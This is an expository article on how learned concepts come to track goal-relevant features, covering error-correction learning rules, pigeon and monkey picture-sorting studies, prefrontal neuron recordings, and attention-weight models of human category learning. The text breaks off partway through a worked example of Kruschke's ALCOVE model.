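# How learned concepts come to track the features that matter for goals

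## What it means for a concept to track useful features

Concept learning is how an animal, a person or an artificial system comes to treat different things as the same. Psychologists study it in pigeons and college students, philosophers ask what the resulting concepts refer to, and computer scientists build systems that learn them. All three fields face the same basic difficulty, which is that any two objects differ in countless ways and a learner has to respond to only a few of them.

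A forager learning which mushrooms to eat is a simple case of a concept coming to track useful features. Cangelosi and Harnad simulated this in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*. Their foragers were small neural networks (programs made of simple units joined by adjustable connections) that moved around a grid of 400 cells containing 40 mushrooms. Each mushroom had or lacked five features, only two of which mattered. The foragers had to eat mushrooms with a black-spotted top, mark the location of those with a dark stalk, and eat, mark and later return to those with both. After each action, the program compared the network's output with the correct one and adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. The foragers learned to respond to the tops and stalks and ignore the other three features.

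A *feature* is a property that can differ between things and that a learner can respond to, such as colour or shape. A *category* is a set of things that a learner treats alike for some purpose, such as the mushrooms to eat in this example. A *concept*, in the broad sense that covers pigeons and neural networks, is the learner's internal state or ability that sorts things into a category and guides what the learner does with them. The black-spotted top is an *invariant* of the edible mushrooms because they all share it while their other features vary. An invariant can also be a combination of features.

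The *goal* is whatever counts as success. For a forager, that is nourishment without poisoning. *Feedback* is a signal, such as food or a correction, that depends on how well the learner did and changes how it responds next time. If a poisonous mushroom tastes good and causes illness only a day later, the taste is feedback that works against the goal. Feedback also presupposes that the learner can get something wrong. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, uses this to distinguish learning from mere physical change, such as sand moving differently in different winds, because sand never makes a mistake.

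### Structure in the world and selection by feedback

One of the two things that can shape a category is the way features cluster in the world, which a learner can pick up without reward. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch called this clustering correlational structure in *Principles of Categorization*. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, and objects that look like chairs are more likely to be good for sitting on than objects that look like cats. A learner can find such patterns by encountering many things and registering which features occur together, which computer scientists call unsupervised learning. In Harnad's example, the only shapes in the world are boomerangs and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and a learner could tell the two apart from the structure of what it saw, with nobody correcting it.

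Newborn chicks are harder to sort by sex because males and females look almost identical. According to Harnad, the leading chick-sexers say that the skill takes years of trial and error under a master. The same chicks can also be sorted by species, and nothing in their appearance shows which sorting is right. A learner needs some outside signal, such as the master's correction, to learn which one the situation calls for. Such feedback is the second influence on categories. It strengthens the learner's response to features that predict success and weakens its response to the others.

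The difference between male and female chicks was visible before anyone learned from feedback to notice it. Harnad describes how Irving Biederman used a computer analysis to identify the shape features that separate them and then taught those features to novices, who were soon sorting chicks almost as well as the top experts. Years of correction had helped the experts find these features among all the others.

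Unlike the features of Rosch's birds, the tops and stalks of the simulated mushrooms are completely uncorrelated. Each of the four combinations occurs ten times, so the top gives no information about the stalk. Rosch observed that the stimuli in traditional laboratory experiments lack structure in the same way. A forager that only looked at the mushrooms would find no natural grouping based on tops and stalks, so it has to rely entirely on correction to learn one. Results from such experiments may therefore overstate how much learners depend on feedback outside the laboratory, where features do cluster.

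A theorem of Satosi Watanabe's, which Harnad retells through the story of the ugly duckling, gives another reason to doubt that structure could ever be enough by itself. Two ducklings are both yellow, and the young swan is not. But one duckling and the swan may both be standing to the left of the other duckling. If every physical and logical property counts equally, the swan has exactly as many in common with a duckling as the ducklings have with each other. Clusters appear only once a perceiver gives some features more weight than others.

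Rosch accepted something close to this. She wrote about the *perceived* world, and held that the attributes a creature perceives depend partly on its functional needs. Harnad goes further and treats natural selection as error-correcting feedback that shaped human colour vision over many generations. If he is right, the successes and failures of our ancestors helped determine even some of the clusters that an individual finds without any reward.

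Co-occurrence alone also picks out too many features. Birds have eyes, feet and skin as reliably as they have wings, beaks and feathers, but only the latter seem to make something a bird. One answer, from the entry on categorization in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that wings distinguish birds from the animals people usually contrast them with, while eyes do not. This is still a matter of correlation, since a feature that every animal has cannot be more common in one group than another. But the correlation depends on which animals birds are compared with, and that depends partly on what the learner needs to tell apart.

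Chick-sexing suggests that the boundary of a category comes from both the world and the goal, since male and female chicks differ and people had a reason to tell them apart. How much each contributes could vary a great deal from case to case. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the objects the same and changing what earns a reward, or by keeping the reward the same and changing which features occur together. The goal presumably contributes most to categories that people build around a purpose, such as foods to avoid on a diet.

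### The error-correction rule

The best-known account of how feedback selects features comes from research on animal conditioning. Gluck (2007) recounts in *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Error Correction in Classical Conditioning* that for much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed an animal would associate a cue with an outcome whenever the two occurred close together. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found otherwise. He taught rats that a light predicted a shock, then presented the light and a tone together before the shock. The rats learned very little about the tone, although it had repeatedly come before the shock. Kamin called this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a rule in which learning depends on how surprising the outcome is.

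The rule gives each feature a weight. On each occasion the learner adds up the weights of all the features present, and the sum *V* is its prediction. The weight of every feature present then changes by

Δ*w* = α × (*r* − *V*)

where *r* is the outcome (1 for a reward, 0 for none) and α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Features that are absent keep their weights. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, point out that this is mathematically the same as the "delta rule" for training simple neural networks, so one piece of arithmetic can describe a rat, a student and a machine.

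Suppose that mushrooms with features 1 and 2 together bring a reward, that mushrooms with feature 2 alone bring none, and that the forager meets the two kinds in turn. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2 for both features. The first four mushrooms have these effects:

| Features present | Outcome | Prediction | Error | Weight 1 afterwards | Weight 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
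| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Feature 2 gains weight at first because it is present when the reward comes, but it loses some each time it appears alone. Feature 1 has no such losses. After thirty mushrooms of each kind, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.03, and they continue towards 1 and 0. Only 1 and 0 remove every error, because feature 2 alone must predict no reward, which leaves feature 1 to predict all of it. Braun (2020), in *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, derives the same end point for a slightly different case, in which the second feature occurs independently of the first and adds nothing to what the first predicts.

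A learner would get a different result by counting. Rosch measured how well a feature indicates a category by its cue validity, the probability that a thing with the feature belongs to the category. Half of the mushrooms with feature 2 bring a reward, so its cue validity for reward is 0.5. But its weight goes to zero because feature 1 already predicts every reward.

Now suppose that the two features always occur together, and always with a reward. The first mushroom raises both weights to 0.2. The next prediction is 0.4, the error is 0.6, and each weight gains another 0.12. The steps shrink as the sum of the weights approaches 1. Both weights started at zero and moved at the same rate, so they settle at 0.5 each.

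That even split does not show which feature matters, since weights of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, would predict the reward equally well. Braun's general formula for the final weights fails here for the same reason. It requires the inverse of a matrix recording how often the features occur together, and that matrix has no inverse when two features always occur together. The final weights depend on where the learner started and how fast it learns about each feature. Kamin's rats began the second stage with a strong weight on the light, so the shock did not surprise them and the tone gained little weight. With no earlier training, the more noticeable of two cues tends to take most of the weight, which psychologists call overshadowing.

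This does the learner no harm as long as the features occur together. But when a mushroom has only feature 2, the forager predicts half a reward, and nothing in its training shows whether that is too high or too low. Artificial systems fail in the same way when they rely on a shortcut, a feature that was correlated with success during training but is not the one the task was meant to teach.

Gluck and Gordon Bower tested whether the rule also describes how people learn. They asked college students to diagnose several hundred invented patients from four symptoms, each time telling the student which of two fictitious diseases was correct. A simple network that learned by the Rescorla–Wagner rule closely predicted how often the students would choose each disease for each of 14 combinations of symptoms. But the rule adds features up one by one, so Gluck and Bower had to give the network extra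 inputs for particular pairs of symptoms when the answer depended on how symptoms combined. The rule also needs a list of features to start with, whereas many learners first have to discover the features.

### Correlating with a feature, using it and representing it

To "track" a feature can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. One meaning is correlation, a statistical relation that any internal state will have with many things that play no part in the learner's behaviour. If a forager has an internal state that becomes active whenever a black-spotted mushroom is in view, and such mushrooms grow mostly on damp ground, the state also correlates with damp ground.

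A learner uses a feature when the presence of that feature affects what the learner does. In the first worked example, the forager can still see feature 2 at the end of training, but the feature's weight is zero, so seeing it no longer affects the prediction. The forager's internal signal still correlates with feature 2, but the forager does not use the feature. An experimenter can test for use by changing one feature, holding the others fixed and checking whether the behaviour changes.

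A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the learner uses to produce behaviour. Such a state can be wrong about what it stands for. If a prankster paints black spots on a toadstool and the forager eats it, the forager's state was mistaken if it stands for "edible", but correct if it stands for "black-spotted", in which case the mistake was eating the toadstool. The same connections and the same meal fit both descriptions, so finding out which features a learner uses does not settle what its states represent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts draws a similar distinction between the things a thinker applies a concept to, sometimes in error, and the things the concept refers to. Philosophers disagree about what fixes reference, and some appeal to the history of successful behaviour that kept the state in use.

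Psychologists' theories of concepts mostly address the separate question of what kind of information people store about a category. The oldest view is that they store a definition. Rosch proposed that they store a prototype, a set of properties that members typically have, which explains why people take longer to classify a penguin as a bird than to classify a robin as one. Others proposed that people store memories of particular examples, or small theories about what causes what. Most researchers now accept that people use prototypes, examples and theories on different occasions. Whichever they use, learners still have to weight some features more than others.

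### Kinds of feedback

Food is the oldest form of feedback in this research. In Harnad's illustration, a pigeon pecks one key for a black circle and another for a white one, and gets food only if it chose correctly. The food depends on what the pigeon did but doesn't explain why the choice was correct. A pigeon that gets nothing learns that it pecked the wrong key, but with more than two keys it would not learn which of the others was right.

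A correction gives the learner more information, because it supplies the right answer whatever the learner chose. Gluck's students and the simulated foragers both received corrections. The foragers also earned points for each correct action, which affected which of them reproduced, so the simulation combined correction within a lifetime with selection across generations.

A game score, like food, only rates what the player did. It may also arrive long after the moves that produced it, so the player has to work out which of many actions earned it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot do this because, as Braun notes, it works only when the reward comes with the cue or immediately after it. Systems that learn games from the score therefore use methods that estimate future reward.

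"Prediction error" has two meanings. In the rule above, it is the difference *r* − *V*, which the learner computes from whatever feedback it gets. Neuroscientists think the activity of certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain signals a similar quantity. In the training of language models, prediction error is itself the feedback. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and training corrects it against the actual text at every step, although nobody has judged whether the model did anything useful. These corrections depend on which words occur with which others, which is correlational structure, so for a language model at this stage of training, learning from feedback and picking up structure are largely the same process. For a pigeon they can be separate, because the experimenter can give grain for any grouping of pictures, including one that cuts across every natural cluster.

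## Pigeons, monkeys and mice rewarded for sorting pictures

### Photographs of people

Most early experiments on animal learning used lights, tones and plain shapes, which the experimenter could describe exactly. In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964), the Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland used ordinary photographs instead. They gave five pigeons food for pecking when a photograph contained people. A person in a photograph can be near or far, seen from behind or half hidden by a tree, and nobody could list the visual features that all such pictures share. The experiment therefore tested whether pigeons could learn a category from feedback when the experimenters could not define it.

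Herrnstein described the procedure in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*. A hungry pigeon stood in a chamber with a screen, a key to peck and a feeder. Each picture stayed on the screen for about a minute. If it showed a person or any part of one, pecking the key sometimes brought grain. If it showed nobody, pecking brought no grain and kept the picture on the screen longer, which delayed the next chance to eat. Each session contained about forty pictures of each kind in random order, drawn from a collection of more than 1,200 slides. Within a few weeks the birds pecked fast at pictures with people and slowly or not at all at the others.

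A pigeon might sort the slides correctly without looking for people, and the design ruled out several ways of doing so. Grain came only now and then, so a bird could not peck once and see whether food followed. The slides appeared in random order, so there was no sequence to learn. They came from all over the world and from many different cameras, so the pictures with people were unlikely to share a photographic quality. Herrnstein and Loveland also checked that a difference in colour between the two sets did not explain the sorting. The birds sorted photographs they had never seen about as accurately as the experimenters could, so they had not just memorised which slides led to food.

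Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the method to trees, water and one particular woman, photographed from time to time over about a year. Each of eleven pigeons learned one of the three categories. The pictures without trees included a vine on a cement wall and a stick of celery, and many pictures without water showed something blue, smooth or shiny. After about 75 training sessions, the birds had ten sessions of entirely new pictures. The experimenters estimated how often a bird would peck faster at an example of its category than at a non-example. They counted only pecks made before a picture's first delivery of grain, so the food itself could not raise the score. Guessing would give 50%. The averages were 85% for trees and 79% for both water and the woman, no worse than in sessions that included familiar pictures.

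According to Dittrich and Adam (2010), Herrnstein and Loveland thought the pigeons had learned so easily because they already had a concept of people. If so, the grain only taught them which of their existing categories was rewarded. Dittrich and Adam doubt that birds see photographs as people do, since the ancestors of birds and mammals separated some 310 million years ago and their visual systems have developed independently since. Pigeons have also learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones and benign breast tissue from malignant, according to the review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. They are very unlikely to have had those categories beforehand, so feedback can teach a bird a new category.

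### Which features the animals used

A bird's mistakes are better evidence of which features it is using than its correct pecks are. Many features of a photograph tend to appear along with people, so a bird could often peck correctly by relying on any of them. A learner that relies on a different feature from the one the experimenter had in mind will make mistakes on pictures that have one feature but not the other.

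The people whom Herrnstein's pigeons missed were mostly distant, faint or partly hidden. The birds also sometimes pecked as if they saw people when a picture contained goats or telephone poles in the distance, or cars and bicycles. A distant pole has roughly the outline of a standing person. Cars often appear in photographs with people, so a bird fed for pictures of people would often have been fed while looking at cars. In the 1976 experiments, birds trained on the same category also found the same non-examples hard, which suggests that they had learned similar features.

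D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained capuchin monkeys to sort slides by whether they showed a person. The monkeys did well on new slides, and their scores alone would have suggested that they had learned the concept "person". But the pictures they mistook for people included a slice of watermelon and a hyena carrying a dead flamingo. Both pictures contain a reddish patch, as do many photographs of faces and hands.

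Such errors can suggest which feature an animal used but can't confirm it, since a slice of watermelon has other features too, such as being curved and edible. Altering the pictures is a stronger test. In *Feature Memorization in Pigeon Concept Formation*, Greene (1983) took a person her pigeons had learned to peck for and placed that person in scenes that had never led to food. The pigeons relied on the scene and responded as if the person were not there.

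Other pigeons have done better on this test. Two birds that earned food for pictures with people pecked at human figures pasted onto unrewarded backgrounds, even when the figures were unfamiliar. Two others, which earned food for pictures without people, pecked at these pasted pictures at an intermediate rate. The features that a bird learns may therefore depend on whether it is rewarded for pictures with people or for pictures without them, although four birds are too few to be sure.

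The same four pigeons could still sort their training photographs after a computer had cut each one into 256 squares, each much smaller than a face, and shuffled them. They did far worse with shuffled versions of new photographs, so they probably recognised the old ones by specks of colour or brightness they remembered from particular pictures. At least two of these birds had therefore learned something about human figures and also memorised details that had nothing to do with people.

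Cook, Wright and Drachman (2012) showed chimeras, pictures that combine parts of different animals, to pigeons that had learned to tell birds from mammals. They concluded that the pigeons had reduced these complicated pictures to a few visual features. The pigeons and monkeys had each learned a concept in the broad sense, but it tracked whatever had accompanied food in their training pictures, which overlapped with "person" but wasn't the same.

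### How far error correction explains the pigeons

We would expect such a mixture from the error-correction rule in conditioning research, which gives weight to any feature that helps predict food. In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) tested how much of the pigeon's ability such a rule can explain. Their stimuli were striped patches that varied only in stripe width and tilt, so each patch corresponds to a point on a flat map.

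In their model, a patch activates its own point on the map and, more weakly, the points around it. Every point has a link to each of the two possible responses. The model adds up the active links to choose a response, and error correction then adjusts those links. Because activity spreads to neighbouring points, learning about one patch also changes the response to patches that look similar. The model has two adjustable numbers, which Turner and Wasserman fitted to the pigeons' data.

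In one task, the category boundary depended on either one feature or both. People learn the one-feature version much faster, presumably because they can put the rule into words ("wide stripes go left"). Turner and Wasserman's pigeons learned both versions equally fast, as did another group of pigeons in an earlier experiment described in the review *Categorization*. When Turner and Wasserman's birds then had to learn a new boundary, their accuracy stayed high where the old and new answers agreed, started near chance for patches in a new part of the map, and started well below chance where the answers had reversed. A bird that worked out the new rule should have improved on all the patches at once. The model produced the same three accuracy curves as the pigeons.

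In another task, the patches of the two categories formed two rings on the map, one inside the other. The pigeons learned this too, although no simple rule about width or tilt would have worked. In a later test, they did better on new patches outside the outer ring or inside the inner one than on the patches they had trained with. Psychologists call this effect peak shift, and the model showed it too. The way the model works suggests that the effect arises because patches on the two rings are close to the opposite category and pick up some of its links, while patches further away do not. The pigeons and the model also learned a version in which each ring was divided into four sections.

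This simple model matched the birds on four quite different tasks, which is good evidence that error correction, combined with generalisation to similar stimuli, is enough for tasks of this kind. It doesn't rule out other explanations, because Turner and Wasserman did not compare their model with any rivals. They also gave the model the two features in advance, whereas pigeons looking at photographs are not given the features. Wasserman (2024), in *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning*, describes another error-driven model, in which each picture has some elements of its own and some that it shares with other pictures in its category. This model fits the shuffled photographs better, but the modeller still decides what the elements are.

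Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons on patterns of five coloured circles. One circle always indicated the correct category. In each pattern, three of the other four circles had colours typical of that category and the fourth had a colour typical of the opposite one. A bird could therefore succeed by using the fully reliable circle alone or by combining the other four.

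If a pigeon follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, starts with all weights at zero and learns equally fast about every circle, the perfect circle ends up with a weight of 0.5 and each of the other four with 0.25. Three of the others point the right way and one the wrong way, so together they contribute 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.5, as much as the perfect circle. The bird should therefore choose at random when the perfect circle points to one category and three of the other four point to the opposite one. Castro and colleagues' pigeons relied on the perfect circle more than the rule predicts. They followed it 76% of the time in tests where most of the other circles conflicted with it. They chose correctly on 80% of trials when it appeared alone, and on only 58% when it was missing.

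A learner could produce this result by learning faster about features that have predicted well, a process that several theories of animal learning call attention. Where the birds pecked gives this explanation some support. Two of them at first pecked mostly at one of the imperfect circles, then switched to the perfect circle after tests in which some circles were missing. Castro and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dittrich and others in which pigeons aimed more of their pecks at the human figures in photographs as their sorting improved.

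However, the six birds differed greatly. One ended up relying entirely on the perfect circle, while four relied on several circles to varying degrees. Some of these differences could arise without any shift of attention, if certain colours or positions were more noticeable to certain birds. Pigeons also tend to peck at things they associate with food, so the shift in where they pecked may be a result of what they had learned and not a cause of it.

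Another finding is harder to explain with Turner and Wasserman's model. Pigeons can learn to give the same response to two categories that look nothing alike. According to the review *Mechanisms of object recognition*, when they then learn something new about one category, it carries over to the other. In the model, learning spreads only between things that look similar. To explain the transfer, the model would need an internal state that both categories activate. Error correction can produce such states in artificial networks with several layers, so the transfer may require a richer internal structure than the model has, but not a different kind of learning.

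### Neurons that follow the category

David Freedman, Earl Miller and colleagues (2001) looked for such internal states in monkeys' brains. In *Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, they used a computer to blend pictures of three cats and three dogs in different proportions. A blend that was more than half dog counted as a dog. The monkey saw one picture, waited a second, saw another, and had to release a lever if both belonged to the same category. The two monkeys were right about 90% of the time, even on blends close to the boundary.

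The blends made it possible to separate a picture's appearance from its category. A picture that is 60% dog looks more like one that is 40% dog than like a pure dog, but it is in the same category as the pure dog. Freedman and colleagues recorded from about 400 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for following rules and plans. Many of the neurons that distinguished between the pictures fired at similar rates for the pure dog and the 60% dog, and at a clearly different rate for a blend just across the category boundary.

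They then retrained one monkey to sort the same pictures into three new categories, each built around one of the original cats and one of the original dogs. After this training, prefrontal neurons distinguished the three new categories and no longer distinguished cats from dogs. The pictures were the same, so the change must have come from the new pattern of rewards. But the electrodes picked up different cells before and after the retraining, so the recordings could not show how any individual neuron had changed.

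Freedman and colleagues (2003) later compared the prefrontal cortex with the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area that responds to object shapes and sends signals to the prefrontal cortex. Inferior temporal neurons carried more information than prefrontal neurons about the appearance of the particular picture, and less about its category. This suggests that the feedback mainly affected a late stage of processing, which used a description of shapes that other tasks could share.

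Sandra Reinert and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse Prefrontal Cortex Represents Learned Rules for Categorization*, used a microscope to record the activity of the same individual neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of mice throughout training. The mice sorted striped patches that, like Turner and Wasserman's, varied in width and tilt, and licked for a reward when a patch belonged to the right category. Only one of the two features determined the category. Once the mice had learned the rule and could apply it to new patches, the experimenters switched the rule to the other feature.

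Cells came to distinguish the categories gradually during training, and at different times. After the switch, some of the cells that had distinguished the first pair of categories took part in the new sorting, while others did not. A neuron that simply drives licking would also respond differently to rewarded and unrewarded patches, but Reinert and colleagues found a smaller group of cells whose activity followed the category itself and matched how the mice treated new patches. The gradual change during training suggests that the mice were building a lasting memory of the categories, because selectivity should have appeared much faster if the prefrontal cortex simply assigned neurons to whatever rule was in force.

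Learning also affects visual areas, at least in mice. Pieter Goltstein, Reinert and colleagues (2021) recorded from nine visual areas while mice learned similar categories, and found that neurons' responses to the patches changed. The changes were most prominent in the postrhinal area, which comes relatively late in visual processing.

### Why differences across a boundary become easier to see

Learning to sort things into categories can make things in different categories easier to tell apart and things in the same category harder to tell apart, even when the physical differences are equal. Psychologists call this learned categorical perception. Robert Goldstone (1994) demonstrated it by training people to sort squares by size or brightness. They became better than untrained people at noticing small differences in the feature they had used, especially near the boundary between categories.

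Artificial networks show the same effect, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain why training should produce it. They consider a network that receives a picture, turns it into activity in a series of layers, and gives a probability for each category. The usual training method penalises the network according to how little probability it gave to the right answer. Some of this penalty is unavoidable because some pictures are ambiguous. The rest, averaged over all pictures, splits into two parts:

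avoidable penalty = [*I*(category; picture) − *I*(category; activity)] + decision error

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The part in brackets is the information about the category that is lost between the picture and the network's last internal layer. The decision error is the penalty for inferring the category badly from that layer. Training therefore pushes the network to preserve whatever in the picture indicates the category, since no other information helps with sorting. According to the theory, the network must first find the right features and then set how finely it registers differences along them.

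To see how the second step leads to categorical perception, take a single feature *x*, such as the proportion of dog in a blend. In earlier work, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal showed that when the network's activity is only slightly noisy, the lost information is approximately

½ ∫ *p*(*x*) *C*(*x*) / *N*(*x*) d*x*

where *p*(*x*) is how common each value of *x* is. *C*(*x*) measures how sharply the probabilities of the categories change with a small change in *x*, and *N*(*x*) measures how sharply the network's activity changes. Both are forms of a statistical quantity called Fisher information. Because *C* is divided by *N*, the loss is greatest where the category is changing quickly and the network barely registers the change. A network that cannot be highly sensitive everywhere does best to make *N* large where *C* is large.

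If the probability of "dog", *P*, rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, *C* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This product is 0.25 at the boundary, where *P* is 0.5, and about 0.01 where *P* is 0.99. A small change in the blend therefore matters about 25 times as much at the boundary as it does among obvious dogs. Noise also matters more near the boundary, because a slight disturbance can change the classification of a borderline dog to "cat" but not that of an obvious dog. Training stretches the network's internal space near the boundary and compresses it elsewhere, so borderline pictures end up further apart.

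Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested this on simple artificial categories and on images of handwritten digits. After training, the two kinds of sensitivity largely matched. Unexpectedly, the theory also showed that the greatest stretching usually occurs slightly to one side of the boundary unless the categories are equally spread out. The theory describes a network that has adapted to the full range of pictures rather than to a limited sample, so it does not show that a particular animal or network will reach that state. It also does not determine what the categories are. If the rewards change, as they did for Freedman's monkey, the boundary moves and the stretching should move with it.

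### Whether the brain categorises from the start

Freedman's results suggest that visual areas first represent a picture's features and the prefrontal cortex then assigns it to a category. Earl Miller, who took part in the 2001 study, and Lisa Feldman Barrett reject this sequence in *Categorization Is "Baked" into the Brain* (2025). They argue that the brain begins to categorise before the picture arrives, using past experience and the body's current needs to predict what it will encounter and how to respond. In their view, incoming signals then confirm or correct the prediction, and a category is a set of situations that call for a similar response, which the brain assembles anew each time.

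As anatomical evidence, they point to the many connections that run from later areas of the brain back to earlier ones, which could carry predictions to the areas that first receive signals from the eyes. The brain also compresses information as it passes from one stage to the next, and compression treats different inputs alike. The changes that Goltstein and colleagues found in the visual cortex of mice fit the view that categories affect more than the final decision.

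These facts are also compatible with the older view. The networks that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal studied have no backward connections when they process a picture, yet their inner layers come to reflect the categories, more strongly in each successive layer. Changes in visual areas could likewise be the lasting effect of past feedback, without any prediction at the moment of seeing. If all compression counts as categorisation, even the eye categorises, and we can no longer use the claim to identify where an animal begins to treat a 60% dog as a dog.

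The speed of vision is another difficulty. Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot (1996) showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. Electrical activity in the brain differed between pictures with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth between brain areas. The viewers could not have predicted which picture was coming, but they knew they were looking for animals, and Barrett and Miller could reply that this goal had prepared their brains in advance. An experimenter could test this by telling a monkey which of two sorting rules will apply and recording from its early visual areas before the picture appears. If those areas are already set up for the category, their activity should differ between the two rules and predict how the monkey sorts pictures near the boundary between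 categories.

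## People learning artificial categories from right-or-wrong feedback

The photographs that pigeons sorted had more features than anyone could list, so experimenters had to work out afterwards which ones the birds had used. Psychologists who study people have more often built the objects from a few features, so they know every feature a learner could respond to and can change which ones matter without changing the objects.

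### Eight objects and six ways to sort them

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961). Each of their eight objects was black or white, triangular or square, and large or small. A learner saw one object at a time, guessed category A or B, and found out whether the guess was right.

Each category contained four objects. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but they reduce to six types of problem if it makes no difference which feature plays which part. This table gives an example of each type:

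| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black triangle | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Small black triangle | A | A | B | B | B | A |
| Large black square | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Small black square | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Large white triangle | B | B | A | B | A | A |
| Small white triangle | B | B | B | A | A | B |
| Large white square | B | A | A | A | A | B |
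| Small white square | B | A | A | A | B | A |

In Type I, colour alone determines the category. Type II requires both colour and shape, because category A consists of the black triangles and the white squares. Neither feature predicts the category by itself, since half of the objects of each colour and half of each shape are in A. An error-correction rule that only adds up the weights of single features therefore cannot learn Type II.

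The remaining types involve all three features. In Type IV, an object belongs to A if it has at least two of the features white, square and small. In Type V, white objects belong to A and black ones to B, except that small white squares belong to B and small black squares to A. Type III also follows a colour rule with two exceptions. In Type VI, changing any one feature of an object changes its category, so knowing only two of its features doesn't help to predict its category.

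People learned Type I fastest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same rate, and finally Type VI. If they had memorised the eight answers for every type, all six would have been equally hard. Shepard and his colleagues concluded that the difficulty depends on how complex a rule the learner needs.

They had also measured how similar the objects looked to people. In *REFRESH*, Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) point out that similarity alone predicts a different order of difficulty, with Type II harder than Types III, IV and V. A large black triangle and a small white square share no features, but they belong to the same category in Type II. People seem to have overcome this by ignoring size, which they could not do in the types that depend on all three features.

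Later experiments have nearly always found Type I easiest and Type VI hardest, but the advantage of Type II over the middle group has been less consistent. Morgan and Johansen (*Comparing methods of category learning*, 2020) list several studies in which it shrank, disappeared or reversed. For example, Kurtz (*Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, 2005) used patterned squares whose features differed less obviously than black and white. The students he tested answered correctly 71% of the time on Type II and 72% on Type IV.

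Instructions also affect how well people do. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes attempts to repeat the experiment online. At first, participants did much worse than people in the laboratory on every type except Type I, and some of them thought the rule changed from one block of trials to the next. Paying them more made no difference. Results came closer to the laboratory ones after the experimenters added questions that participants had to answer correctly before starting. Even then, error rates on Types II and IV fell at a similar pace, although 73% of people mastered Type II and only 56% mastered Type IV.

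The same article cites researchers who argued, from a series of laboratory experiments, that the Type II advantage depends on how strongly the instructions emphasise verbal rules. That would make sense if people find Type II easy because they can put it into words ("black triangles and white squares"). The order of difficulty may therefore reflect what people were trying to do as well as how they learn from feedback.

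### Attention as a set of weights

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, explains the effect of ignoring a feature without any verbal rules. The model assumes that people remember individual examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them. The similarity of two objects is

similarity = exp(−*c* × Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ)

where *d*ₖ is the difference between the objects on feature *k*. The *attention weight* *w*ₖ is a number that sets how much a difference on that feature counts. The weights add up to 1, so paying more attention to one feature means paying less to the others. The constant *c* sets how quickly similarity falls as the differences grow. Identical objects have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0.

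Suppose objects have two features and *c* is 2. If both weights are 0.5, a difference of 1 on either feature gives a similarity of exp(−2 × 0.5) = 0.37. If the weights change to 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 1 on the first feature gives exp(−1.8) = 0.17, while the same difference on the second gives exp(−0.2) = 0.82. Objects that differ only on the second feature now count as nearly the same.

The model predicts the chance that a person will choose a category by dividing the object's total similarity to that category's examples by its total similarity to the examples in both categories. If only the first of the two features determines the category, the change in weights raises the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 86%.

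The same arithmetic shows how attention could make Type II easier than Type IV. With three features, equal attention weights and *c* = 6, the model gives the right answer 79% of the time on Type II and 84% on Type IV, so Type IV is easier, as similarity alone predicts. When the weights for Type II change to 0.5 for colour, 0.5 for shape and 0 for size, its accuracy rises to 91%. Type IV gains nothing from uneven weights, because its three features are equally informative.

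The result depends on *c*, however. If *c* is only 2, the same change of weights raises accuracy on Type II from 55% to 61%, just short of the 62% for Type IV. A low *c* describes a learner who finds the objects hard to tell apart. This might partly explain why Kurtz found no advantage for Type II with his less distinctive squares.

### How models learn the weights

Nosofsky's formula describes the effect of attention but not how a learner arrives at useful weights. John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992) is a network that learns these weights from its errors. Each example has its own internal unit, which becomes more active the more similar the example is to the object in view. Links from the units to the categories determine the answer. After feedback, the model adjusts both the links and the attention weights in the direction that would have reduced the error.

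Suppose four objects vary in colour and shape, with the black ones in category A and the white ones in B. For simplicity, the model has a single output, whose target is +1 for A and −1 for B. In this example, *c* is 2, both attention weights are 0.5, and early training has given the black examples links of +0.5 and the white ones links of −0.5.

Now a black triangle appears. Its own unit has an activity of 1, the units for the black square and the white triangle have 0.37, and the unit for the white square has 0.14. The output is 0.5 × (1 + 0.37 − 0.37 − 0.14) = 0.43, so the error is 0.57. The weight of each feature then changes by

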